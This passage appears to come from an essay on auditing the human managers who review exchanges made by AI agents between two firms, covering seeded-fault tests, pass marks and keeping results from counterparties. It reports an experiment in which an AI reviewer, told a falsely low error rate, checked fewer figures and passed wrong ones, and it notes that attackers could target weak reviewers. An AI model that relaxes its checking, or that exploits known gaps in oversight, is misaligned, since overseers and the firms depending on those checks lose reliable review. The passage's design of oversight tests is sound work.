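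The manager's beliefs about the agent may also matter. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions gave an error rate one tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond differently, but A has little to gain from telling its manager that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

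Whoever tests the gate should be careful about punishing managers for the faults they miss. A manager who fears for her job can catch every planted fault by refusing almost every exchange, and the tester would discover this only by including matching exchanges without faults and seeing that she refused those too.

Finally, A has good reasons to keep its results from B. If B learns that A's manager misses 40% of faults, it might bargain less honestly or use the figure in a dispute, and an attacker who saw the figure would know to target that manager. TSA's covert-test results, for example, are classified. But without any information about the results, B can't tell whether the manager it relies on catches any faults.

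An outside tester could run 20 seeded requests at each firm, then tell each firm its own score and only whether the other passed. If the pass mark is 17 catches, a manager who misses 5% of faults would pass about 98% of the time, and one who misses 30% would pass about 11% of the time. The firms' agreement could give a firm that fails one month to improve its gate and take a new test, with a lower limit on unreviewed orders until it passes.
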